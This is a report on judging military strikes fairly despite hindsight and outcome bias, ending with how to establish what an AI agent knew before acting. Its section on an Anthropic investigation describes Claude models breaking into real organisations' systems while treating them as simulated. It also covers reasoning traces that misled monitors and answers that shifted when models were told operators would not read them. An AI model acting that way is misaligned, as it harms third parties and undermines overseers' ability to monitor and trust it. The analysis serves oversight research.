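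German law has a similar offence, under which the attacker must have been certain that the attack would cause excessive harm. Klein had expected none, and the prosecutor closed the case in April 2010. A critic quoted in Jungle World accepted that nothing so far suggested a war crime, but pointed out that ordinary homicide offences require less intent and that one covers negligence. The prosecutor's press release, *Ermittlungsverfahren wegen des Luftangriffs vom 4. September 2009 eingestellt* (Bundesanwaltschaft, 2010), also ruled out offences under the ordinary criminal code. German law treats a killing that the law of war permits as justified, so the ordinary charges depended on whether the attack was lawful. It therefore mattered that the prosecutor thought Klein had done everything feasible.

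Lawyers disagree about whether a mistake must be reasonable to protect someone from conviction. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact only if it "negates the mental element" of the crime. Most writers Piątkowski surveys conclude that an honest mistake is enough, since a person who sincerely believes that no civilians are present does not know that the attack will kill any. English judges reasoned the same way in the case of *Morgan*.

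The opposite reading requires the mistake to be reasonable as well as honest, because otherwise a commander would gain by not looking. Piątkowski cites the criminal lawyer Robert Cryer, who would interpret Article 32 in light of the rule on command responsibility, under which a commander may be liable for what he should have known. However, that rule mainly concerns crimes by subordinates, and Article 32 does not mention reasonableness, so the honest-mistake reading fits the text better. That reading is also less lenient than it looks, because a court may refuse to believe that anyone sincerely made a very unreasonable mistake. As of 2013, Piątkowski knew of no defendant who had tested the point before the International Criminal Court or the special tribunals.

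The Galić judgment lowered the mental threshold for another crime, directly attacking civilians, to recklessness. Nasu objects that a commander who knowingly accepts a lawful risk to civilians could then look like a criminal, and notes that the drafters of the Rome Statute left recklessness out.

Large organisations can also make serious mistakes without anyone having a guilty mind. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because its planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav supply agency. The committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. A review limited to criminal responsibility would miss that someone had failed to check the address.

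### Judging without the commander's file

Abdul Hanan, who lost two sons at Kunduz, spent years trying to get the prosecutor's decision reviewed. German courts turned him down, and other relatives sued for compensation without success. A ruling published by HRR-Strafrecht upheld the prosecutor's refusal to let a lawyer see the secret parts of the file. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had investigated the strike effectively. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, the court noted that civilian prosecutors had reviewed evidence that nobody could have tampered with, including audio recordings. The judgment concerned the investigation and does not establish that the strike was lawful. ECCHR, which supported Hanan, expressed disappointment in its statement *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021) but welcomed the finding that Germany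 had been obliged to investigate.

Nasu's article is about how outsiders can judge such cases objectively. Commanders apply the law to what they know, while courts and fact-finding missions often have only evidence of the damage, some witnesses and whatever the army releases. He argues that outsiders then tend to infer a breach from the result, or to demand that the army prove its innocence. His example is a 2022 ruling by a Dutch civil court that the bombing of a walled compound in Afghanistan had been indiscriminate. The court ruled this way because it had not seen enough data to show that a reasonable commander would have considered the compound a military objective.

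He proposes that reviewers defer to military judgement when they lack expertise or information. They should look for verifiable facts showing that the target could not have been military, or that the civilian deaths could not have been justified. They should also consider the attacker's resources and look for repeated failures in how a force selects and checks its targets. In his example, Eritrean aircraft flew four sorties against an Ethiopian airfield in 1998 and dropped cluster bombs on a civilian neighbourhood in two of them. A claims commission could not establish the cause and did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians. But it held that the repeated failures, and Eritrea's inaction afterwards, showed a lack of essential care.

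This approach protects commanders from being judged on a reviewer's guesswork, but it can miss a single careless strike and gives armies a reason to withhold their records. At Kunduz it would almost certainly clear Klein, since tankers held by the Taliban were a plausible military target and an outsider could not have reconstructed the calls to the informant. Nasu accepts that outside review will miss some breaches, and he expects technical errors by military AI to be among them. But his case for deference depends on the reviewer's lack of information. An AI agent with a complete decision record of its own strike would not have that reason to defer, and would have to decide whether the checks it skipped had been feasible.

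## What a strike's outcome proves, and how it sways human judges

Civilian deaths can be evidence of a careless decision for outsiders who cannot see the commander's file. But people tend to infer far more from an outcome than it supports, and experiments have found this tendency in judges, pilots and military officers as well as students.

### Damage as circumstantial evidence

Geoffrey Corn, a retired officer who once headed the US Army's law-of-war branch, objects to what he calls "effects-based condemnations", in which critics conclude from the destruction alone that someone committed a war crime. In *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, Corn (2024) starts from how the Rome Statute defines its crimes. Wilful killing is a result crime, so a prosecutor has to prove that somebody died. Intentionally attacking civilians is a conduct crime, which is complete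 once the attack begins, even if every shell misses. Launching a disproportionate attack is also a conduct crime, although its official title refers to "excessive incidental death, injury, or damage". A commander who launches an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm commits the crime even if the harm never happens.

Damage is therefore circumstantial evidence, a fact from which a court may infer another fact. The US military's standard jury instruction gives the example of a street that is wet in the morning, which suggests it rained overnight. A burst pipe would also explain the wet street, just as bad intelligence or a faulty weapon would also explain dead civilians. In Corn's view, widespread damage can justify an investigation and a charge, and sometimes gives the defence a case to answer, but it should rarely be enough for a conviction because the prosecution must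 rule out every other reasonable explanation.

Corn accepts that damage may sometimes be close to conclusive, as when an attack devastates an area with no sign of any military value and nothing suggests a genuine mistake. Proportionality is harder to judge from damage, because the court also needs to know what advantage the commander expected. Corn imagines a commander who bombs an army field kitchen knowing that it is inside a primary school full of children. Even in this extreme case, the proof of guilt comes from what the commander knew beforehand.

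Corn would add five kinds of evidence: what the commander knew about the enemy, what precautions he took, whether his other operations followed a similar pattern, how he responded to suspected violations by his subordinates, and whether he had a motive such as driving civilians out. The trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina shows why context matters. His order to attack the city of Knin with artillery, together with the damage to civilian property, looked like proof that he meant to shell civilians. But his artillery commander explained that the army had already selected military targets in the city, and that he had understood the order to mean those.

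This list works better for deliberate crimes than for carelessness. Corn expects illegal attacks to form a pattern, because a commander who wants to kill civilians probably has little regard for the law in general. But a normally careful commander can still skip one important check on one night, and a good record of training and precautions is weak evidence about that night.

A more serious difficulty is that the attacker holds most of the evidence on Corn's list. He concedes that an attack's effects are nearly always the main information available to the public. If outcomes prove little and the military keeps everything else secret, victims may have no way to establish a breach. Corn asks whether a court should ever hold it against defendants if they resist handing over evidence about their decisions. At the least, heavy civilian losses are a good reason to demand that evidence, and a refusal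 to produce it deserves some suspicion, though a military may have legitimate reasons for secrecy.

### How much one death should change a reviewer's mind

Invented numbers can illustrate how strong the evidence is. Suppose 10 per cent of a military's strike decisions are unreasonable. Civilians die in 60 per cent of strikes that follow unreasonable decisions and in 15 per cent of those that follow reasonable ones. In 1,000 strikes, the results would be as follows.

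| | Civilians killed | No civilians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unreasonable decision** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Reasonable decision** | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| **All strikes** | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

If a reviewer knows only that civilians died, the chance that the decision was unreasonable is 60 ÷ 195, or about 31 per cent, up from 10 per cent before the reviewer learned of the deaths. That increase is ample reason to open an investigation, but more than two-thirds of the strikes that killed civilians still followed reasonable decisions. If no civilians died, the chance falls to 40 ÷ 805, or about 5 per cent, so the absence of civilian deaths does not prove that the decision was reasonable.

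The answer depends heavily on how common unreasonable decisions are. If they made up 30 per cent of all decisions, the chance that a deadly strike came from an unreasonable one would be about 63 per cent. Two observers can therefore reasonably disagree about the same strike if one trusts the air force's usual standards and the other does not.

Repeated deaths are much stronger evidence. Now suppose 10 per cent of units habitually skip an important check, and the death rates for careless and careful units are the same as before. Each deadly strike multiplies the odds that a unit is careless by 60 ÷ 15 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 16 to 9 (a 64 per cent chance) after two deadly strikes and 64 to 9 (88 per cent) after three. This calculation assumes the strikes are otherwise unrelated. If all three relied on the same wrong map, they count as little more than one piece of evidence.

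### When the decision record is available

These calculations apply to a reviewer who knows nothing else about the strike. But two strikes could have identical decision records: the same images and reports, the same checks made and omitted, and the same estimate of a 2 per cent chance that civilians were inside. If one kills a family and the other hurts nobody, the two decisions must still get the same verdict under the Rendulic rule. Once the reviewer has a complete record, including what the omitted checks would have revealed, the outcome adds no evidence about the decision.

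Real records are never complete, so a reviewer can still learn from a strike's outcome. It may expose an error in the record, for example if the log describes an empty courtyard and rescuers find eight bodies there. The reviewer can also use it to decide which facts to look for, such as whether a feasible check would have found the families at Amiriyah.

Many outcomes can also show that an agent's estimates are unreliable. Suppose an AI agent puts the chance of civilian deaths at 2 per cent in each of 200 strikes. If its estimates are right, about four of the strikes will kill civilians. If forty do, the estimates were far too low, and nobody can reasonably accept the agent's next 2 per cent at face value. But these figures don't show that anyone should have distrusted the first estimate.

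### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a residential courtyard. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Analysts had watched the car for about eight hours and believed it belonged to an Islamic State cell preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

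The Pentagon at first defended the strike, but admitted in September that it had been a mistake. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed it and reported in November that he had found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once analysts had linked the car to the Islamic State, ordinary errands looked like preparations for an attack. But Said found no violation of the law, including the law of war.

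The deaths showed that the analysts had been wrong about Ahmadi, and without them the military would probably have recorded a successful strike. But they did not show whether the mistake was reasonable, which depended on the intelligence about the car and on how well the analysts had tested their suspicion against other explanations. Said's verdict does not fully settle that question either, because he was a senior officer reviewing his own country's armed forces and much of the evidence was classified.

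Said found that the surveillance video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, which was enough time to call off the strike, but he thought someone watching live could easily have missed the child. He may have been right, but this finding is especially hard to judge in hindsight because a viewer who knows that children died in that courtyard will search the picture for a child. A fair test would be to show the footage to trained analysts who don't know what happened and count how many notice the child.

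### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. American records still listed the site as military. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the neighbouring base by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database for preparing targets.

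There were other warnings. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved some strikes based on them anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for speed, and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, adds that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody from the teams responsible for limiting civilian harm had reviewed the site.

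Some US staff had also relied on Maven, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system, to catch old or conflicting intelligence. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, but it did not check for these problems. Palantir later added tools for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

Most of these details come from anonymous officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. Senior officials intended in October 2026 to withhold the report until after the congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

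A UN fact-finding mission did publish its findings in September. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it or updating its target data. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted "recklessly". The White House responded that only Iran had committed war crimes. The mission had also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports.

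If the press accounts are accurate, the case for a failure of precautions is strong. A commander can't search every US government database, but a warning that a target record is out of date is a direct reason to check it. Recent satellite images would have shown a playground. The war-crime finding is less certain because it depends on recklessness, which Corn does not accept as sufficient under the Rome Statute.

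All the evidence of fault in this case dates from before the missiles landed. The deaths gave journalists and investigators a reason to look for it.

### How knowing the result changes the remembered danger

The reviewers of the Kabul and Minab strikes at least tried to reconstruct the earlier decision. Psychologists have been studying how well people do this since the 1970s. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate how likely each of four endings had been. Students who did not know the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, while students who had read that the British won put it at about 57 per cent. Fischhoff told other groups that one of the other three endings had occurred, and each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than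 the uninformed students did. In a second experiment, he asked informed students to answer as they would have done without knowing the result, but their estimates were still biased towards the ending they had been told.

Later researchers divided hindsight bias into three components, which Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe as independent of one another:

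- *Memory distortion* occurs when people recall their earlier forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. Researchers test for it by recording a forecast, revealing the answer and asking for the forecast again.
- *Foreseeability* is a person's impression of having seen the outcome coming.
- *Inevitability* is the impression that the outcome was bound to happen, whether or not anyone could have known.

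Judgments of foreseeability and inevitability can move in opposite directions after a bad result. Groß and Bayen cite an experiment in which people who had lost money on a risky, fictitious share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than beforehand. In another study, people who had missed an attractive deal came to think that missing it had been inevitable. Both shifts may protect people from regret or disappointment, although Groß and Bayen call the evidence for that explanation inconclusive.

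An officer whose strike has killed civilians might therefore say that the deaths were unavoidable and that nobody could have foreseen them, while also remembering a higher forecast than the one on record. The false memory makes the officer look more worried beforehand, while the claim that nobody could have foreseen the deaths makes the officer look less to blame. A reviewer who asks only "Did you expect this?" may get an answer that mixes the memory with both claims. Reviewers therefore need to ask about the recorded forecast separately, and so do people who test language models.

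### How the result changes blame

Fischhoff's students had to estimate a probability themselves. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey removed most of that uncertainty in their 1988 studies. In one case, a surgeon decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8 per cent of patients. Students rated the decision as worse when the patient died than when he recovered, although both versions stated the 8 per cent risk. Across five studies of medical decisions and gambles, students rated the same choices higher when they turned out well. Students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but their ratings still depended on outcomes.

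Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments, with 2,043 participants, on how the two biases combine. In the first, 169 Americans read about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

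Readers of the second version thought that a flood had been more likely and that the farmer had had less reason to rule it out. They also rated her as more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. A statistical analysis suggested that the flood increased blame mainly by changing what readers thought she should have expected. For punishment, only about a third of the outcome's effect came through such beliefs, and the rest came more directly from the deaths.

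These readers may have been reasoning correctly. Nobody had told them how often the river floods, and a flood is some evidence that floods are common, just as a civilian death is some evidence of a careless strike. Kneer and Skoczeń's later experiments partly answer this objection. The outcome had a much smaller effect when the same people compared both versions, which suggests that most of them did not endorse its influence on reflection, except on punishment. Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the result, or to imagine other outcomes, reduced the bias somewhat. Having an expert state what the risk had been before the outcome reduced it most.

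For a strike, the closest equivalent to that expert is a sound estimate written down before the attack. It can correct a reviewer's sense of how likely the harm was, but it may not remove outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's study were given the exact probability and still marked the surgeon down for the bad outcome.

### Lawyers, officers and soldiers

*Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) describes the experiment closest to a military investigation. Broude and Levy wrote three accounts of military decisions, one inspired by the Kunduz strike. Participants read the same facts, except that some learned civilians had died and others learned none had. They then judged whether the decision had been proportionate and lawful. Under the Rendulic rule, both versions should have received the same answers.

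*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019), an account for the University of Melbourne, describes four groups of participants: students in Israel with field combat experience, students in Israel without it, students in Melbourne, and officers of the Australian Defence Force. All four groups showed outcome bias, and most participants were more inclined to call an attack unlawful if civilians had died. The Israeli students with combat experience resisted the bias best, and the Australian officers resisted it better than some of the others. Broude and Levy conclude that expertise reduces the bias somewhat, and that operational experience may help more than legal expertise.

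This is good evidence that outcomes affect judgments about the law of war, because the researchers varied only the outcome. The evidence about experience is weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign people to fight in a war, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Combat veterans might also be more lenient towards attackers in general. A group that approved nearly every attack would show little outcome bias because its verdicts had little room to change, but it would be no better at spotting careless decisions.

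Studies of other professions also give reason for caution. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which professional judges showed hindsight bias in a criminal case, although earlier evidence on judges was sparse and inconsistent. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, describes a study in which experienced pilots rated decisions in simulated flights as worse when the outcome was bad. Flying and combat both involve quick decisions under uncertainty, so it is unclear why combat experience should protect people from outcome bias if flying experience does not.

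Levy suggests giving investigators more exposure to decisions with both good and bad outcomes, perhaps using virtual reality to convey conditions in the field. She does not recommend simply handing investigations to experienced officers, since they may be overconfident. She also warns that people take fewer risks if they expect others to judge them in hindsight, which could make commanders afraid to launch attacks that the law permits.

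Hiding a strike's outcome from reviewers would not make them agree, either. *Unreliable protection* (2020) tested how laypeople, experts and military officers apply the proportionality rule. The experts and officers understood the principle well in the abstract, but their verdicts on particular cases varied too widely to give civilians reliable protection. Two reviewers may therefore disagree about a strike even if its outcome has biased neither of them.

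## Establishing what an AI agent knew and expected before its strike

A complete decision record would let a reviewer judge a strike without inferring anything from the deaths. But the legal test is what people knew and could have found out, which may differ from what their software had retrieved. Today's agents also often leave incomplete or misleading records.

### Whose knowledge counts

The duties to verify targets and weigh expected civilian harm fall on people and states. Under the US *Law of War Manual*, these rules bind persons, not weapons. In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise holds that when AI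 is used, the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must comply with the law. An agent that classifies "its own" strike is therefore judging whether the people and the state behind it did their duty, and its searches and estimates are part of the evidence.

Suppose an agent retrieves a report that families sleep in a bunker, but leaves it out of the summary it sends an officer, who honestly believes the bunker is empty. If the officer could have opened the report with one click, a reviewer should ask whether a reasonable officer would have done so. If the software gave him no way to see it, he may have acted reasonably, and the fault lies with whoever designed, tested or deployed the agent. The state may still have breached its duty to verify, since its own systems held the report.

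Drone crews already face a version of this problem. The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale point out in their chapter of *Honest Errors?* that a military spreads knowledge among its personnel and withholds some of it, according to Hayashi's summary for the Lieber Institute. A crew can hardly check all the data behind a target, but whether it reasonably believes the target is legitimate may depend on how people higher up decided that it was. By the same reasoning, an officer's reliance on an agent is only as reasonable as the way the agent reached its assessment.

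### What is available to a system with many databases

Hayashi lists as an unanswered question what "available" information would mean for a non-human decision-maker. Lawyers decide whether a check was feasible by weighing factors such as the time it takes and the danger to aircraft. Under these factors, software seems to be held to a stricter standard than people, because a database query takes seconds and endangers nobody.

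An agent with access to everything still has to choose where to look. Suppose it can search 40 databases but searches only three, and one of the other 37 contains a note that the target is now a school. After the strike, a reviewer who knows about the school will find the note with a single query. Before the strike, the agent would have needed a reason to pick that database, or time to search them all. Searching the other 37 at ten seconds each would take about six minutes, which is clearly feasible for a target planned days ahead, as at Minab, but perhaps not for a vehicle about to drive away.

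A fair review needs a record of which sources the agent could have searched, what it had permission to open and how long each search would have taken. It also needs dated copies of the databases, because analysts may correct an entry after a strike, and a later query would return the corrected version. If nobody had connected the agent to the relevant database, reviewers need to consider whether its operators should have done so.

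Tae Hoon Kim, another contributor to *Honest Errors?*, found that abundant and accurate intelligence in recent wars did little to prevent mistakes caused by negligence, poor judgment and fatigue. Software doesn't get tired, but it can misinterpret the information it finds.

### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Their instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Because the models repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation in their reasoning traces, Anthropic at first concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake.

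In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. By then it had found a fourth incident and studied the first three closely. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. The case involved no weapons or civilians, but it raises the questions lawyers ask about Colonel Klein. The models treated protected systems as legitimate targets, so investigators had to work out whether the models sincerely believed they were legitimate and whether the evidence justified that belief.

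The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classed 79 per cent of the evidence as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real only about 1 per cent of the time. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and otherwise did not address whether it was real.

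This comparison resembles the reasonable-commander test, but it isn't quite fair to the original model, because the copies were asked a direct question and had not read the instructions that described the exercise as simulated. A reasonable commander may give some weight to a false briefing. The stronger criticism is that Mythos 5 saw many signs that the network was real but never systematically tested whether it was. An internal research model did run such tests, but interpreted the results in favour of continuing. In its reasoning, it classed 31 per cent of the evidence as real, while a separate copy classed 66 per cent that way.

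Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network and the name nearly matched that of the fictional target. When investigators replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of runs. The planners who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade made a similar mistake when they relied on a wrong address without checking it.

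Anthropic was reviewing its own product and relied heavily on language models to classify the evidence. However, its findings are more credible because they contradicted its earlier, more favorable account. Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the same incidents.

### Logs and summaries

The investigation was possible because Anthropic had kept transcripts of what the models read, wrote and did. Such logs are the best evidence of what information an agent had, but weaker evidence of what it used, since a report can be in an agent's context without affecting its estimate.

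Even when logs are kept, a search can miss the relevant ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts.

An agent that works for many hours produces more text than its context can hold, so its software periodically replaces older text with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 per cent of answers. The rate then fell sharply, reached almost zero after the first compaction, and rose to about 40 per cent after the second.

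Anthropic did not establish what the summaries had changed. But the jumps suggest that an agent's reported beliefs can depend on which summary it is working from. A reviewer therefore needs the original text as well as every summary that replaced it.

### Whether a reasoning trace explains the action

Logs record what an agent retrieved, while a reasoning trace may also show how the agent interpreted it. But the reasons in the trace may not be the ones that led to the action. One way to check is to change the facts behind a stated reason, rerun the model from that point and see whether the action changes.

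When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic varied how strongly the evidence suggested that the target was real. Stronger signs raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Its statements about the simulation therefore explain little of what it did. They still had some relevance, because the model completely abandoned its original route when a line was inserted stating explicitly that the system was live on the public internet. In 22 per cent of those runs, it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

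The reasoning trace of Opus 4.7 was a better guide. The model's behaviour suggested that it was relying on supposed permission. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining runs only read data. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero. Reasoning traces can be informative for one model and misleading for another from the same developer, so a reviewer has to test them case by case.

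A misleading trace can also persuade the reviewer. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. This suggests that a reviewer should first assess a strike from the inputs and actions alone. But removing the reasoning altogether would lose evidence. The same monitor detected the harm in the internal research model's case only because the model had described it in its reasoning.

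### Why the reasoning may be missing

An operator may not have a readable trace of the agent's reasoning. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, software that calls the company's models cannot see their reasoning, and the system discards it between steps of a conversation. Users receive only a summary, as OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains. Anthropic also returned summaries for its Claude 4 models. Amazon sells access to Claude too, and according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the full reasoning comes back in encrypted form. A military using such a service could archive everything it received and still be unable to read the agent's reasoning. It could keep the full text if it ran an openly available model on its own computers.

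The agent may also lose access to its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* says that, as of October 2025, the company's software automatically removed reasoning from previous turns before the model continued. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, newer Claude models can build on earlier reasoning if the operator sends it back, but each block of reasoning is tied to the instructions, tools and messages before it. If someone has changed any of these, Anthropic returns an error, and the operator can continue only by dropping the affected reasoning.

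This rule helps a strike review by making it harder to attach genuine reasoning to an altered history. But an operator who replaces early messages with a summary may make the agent's original reasoning unusable. If the agent later explains its decision, it will then work from the summary and its visible outputs, much as an outside reader would.

### Later questions and internal signals

A reviewer without a trace might ask the agent what it had thought. Anthropic's investigators paused transcripts and asked the models such questions, and the answers depended on how they asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when the investigators promised that its operators would not read the reply. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the investigators asked why it was continuing despite that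 risk, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most.

Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the opposite direction. It first claimed to have permission in 75 per cent of answers, but when investigators asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. These admissions were correct, but they do not prove that the model had known this all along, because the second question drew attention to the missing permission. An admission under questioning is therefore no better than a denial as evidence of what a model believed earlier.

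Models seem to carry some information about their own errors that only partly shows in their output. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B more than 7,000 trivia questions and then had it check its answers. It marked 68 per cent of its wrong answers as correct. They also examined its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, at the position just after each answer.

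One experiment measured how well different signals separated the errors a model would catch from those it would miss, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's activations scored 0.96, while the best combination of outward signals, including the model's stated confidence, scored 0.72. The experiment used short factual answers and a fairly small model, so it doesn't show that activations would reveal an agent's doubts about a target.

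Anthropic looked for such doubts in Mythos 5, using a tool that translates activations into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool produced a sign that the environment was real. But the tool can invent content, and Anthropic treated the result as weak evidence. Activations also disappear once the model has run, and recomputing them requires the same model and the complete original text. A military that updates the model or deletes the reasoning can no longer recompute them.

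Neither study shows that a model can report an internal state from a session that has closed.

### Estimates stated before acting

An estimate that an agent writes down before a strike is useful evidence of what the agent expected, even if the estimate is badly wrong. It doesn't establish whether anyone should have trusted the estimate.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model was overconfident. In another experiment, they offered models a series of nine contracts, each earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. They chose tasks that each model could solve only half the time, and all the models continued to overestimate their chances after seeing earlier results. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models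 became more overconfident as they worked.

Despite their overconfidence, the models in the contract experiment made roughly rational decisions to accept or decline, given the probabilities they had stated. This suggests that an agent's stated estimate can reflect what it acts on, unlike Mythos 5's remarks about its simulation. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may be more or less overconfident, but a reviewer can run the same check on a newer agent by comparing its recorded estimates with its choices.

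Training can make such estimates more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at every step how likely it was to complete its whole task. Before training, its confidence was little better than chance at separating steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. After training, it scored between 0.68 and 0.85 on this measure in three simulated environments, but a formula using only the step number and output length did better in two of them. In live tests, the trained agent was better at recognising hard tasks than at telling whether a particular attempt would succeed. A targeting agent with the same weakness might know that night strikes in cities are risky without having learned anything about the house it was targeting.

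Most agents learn from results alone. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, call this the hindsight trap. An agent that succeeded as it expected receives the same training signal as one that succeeded by a lucky guess. Their method has the model predict the outcome between choosing an action and receiving a score, and gives extra weight in training to cases where the prediction was wrong.

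By the end of training on science questions, 34 per cent of the answers that the ordinary model predicted would be right were wrong, compared with 21 to 25 per cent under the new method. But a simpler version that gave extra weight only to failures reached 25 per cent, so recording the expectation may account for only part of the gain. Accurate predictions also don't make conduct lawful. Zhang and colleagues would call an agent well calibrated if it predicted that it would fail and then failed. By the same logic, an agent that predicted its strike would kill a hundred civilians, and then killed that many, would have made an accurate forecast.

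All three studies measured confidence in completing a task. An agent that records "95 per cent confident" before a strike may mean only that the missile will hit the building. The decision record needs separate estimates of whether the target is military, whether civilians are present and how many of them might die. It should also include the exact wording of each question, since Mythos 5's answers changed with the wording.

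### Notes that change after the result

*Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps forecasts and results separate for agents that operate websites, phones and command lines. Before each action, a language model estimates whether the action will help. After the task ends, another model call labels the action as productive or not. The system stores that label beside the original estimate without replacing it, and adds no new records until the task is over, so that later results cannot influence earlier estimates. In tests with three models, using these records as examples made subsequent estimates more accurate.

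A strike record could use the same separation, but it would need more detail. Zeng and colleagues store shortened descriptions of the situation and the feedback, and a summary may omit the fact in dispute. A reviewer would also need to know which past cases the agent had consulted, because the agent based its estimate partly on them.

An agent's own memory offers less protection, because the agent may add lessons or revise its notes once it knows the result. For example, Anthropic's internal research model accepted in a reply to investigators that its simulation theory lacked support, and said it would rewrite that part of its notes to record the verified facts. Such a rewrite is sensible in the middle of a task, but after a strike it would erase the evidence of what the agent had got wrong. The software should let an agent add dated corrections but not alter the original entry.

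## Whether a language model can recover a forecast once it knows the outcome

A reviewer can read an agent's original estimate if it was logged. Otherwise someone has to reconstruct it, and the obvious candidate is the agent, which may have read the damage assessment by then. Researchers have tested how well language models ignore a known outcome, using everyday events, forecasting questions and hospital cases. The results depend heavily on how the model learned the outcome and how the researchers worded the question.

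### The reconstruction shift

Suppose a model learns that something happened and then estimates the probability it would have given beforehand. The *reconstruction shift* is this estimate minus the probability it actually gave before it learned the outcome, and a positive shift is hindsight bias. For the bunker agent that estimated 2 per cent and later reconstructed it as 20, the shift is +18 points.

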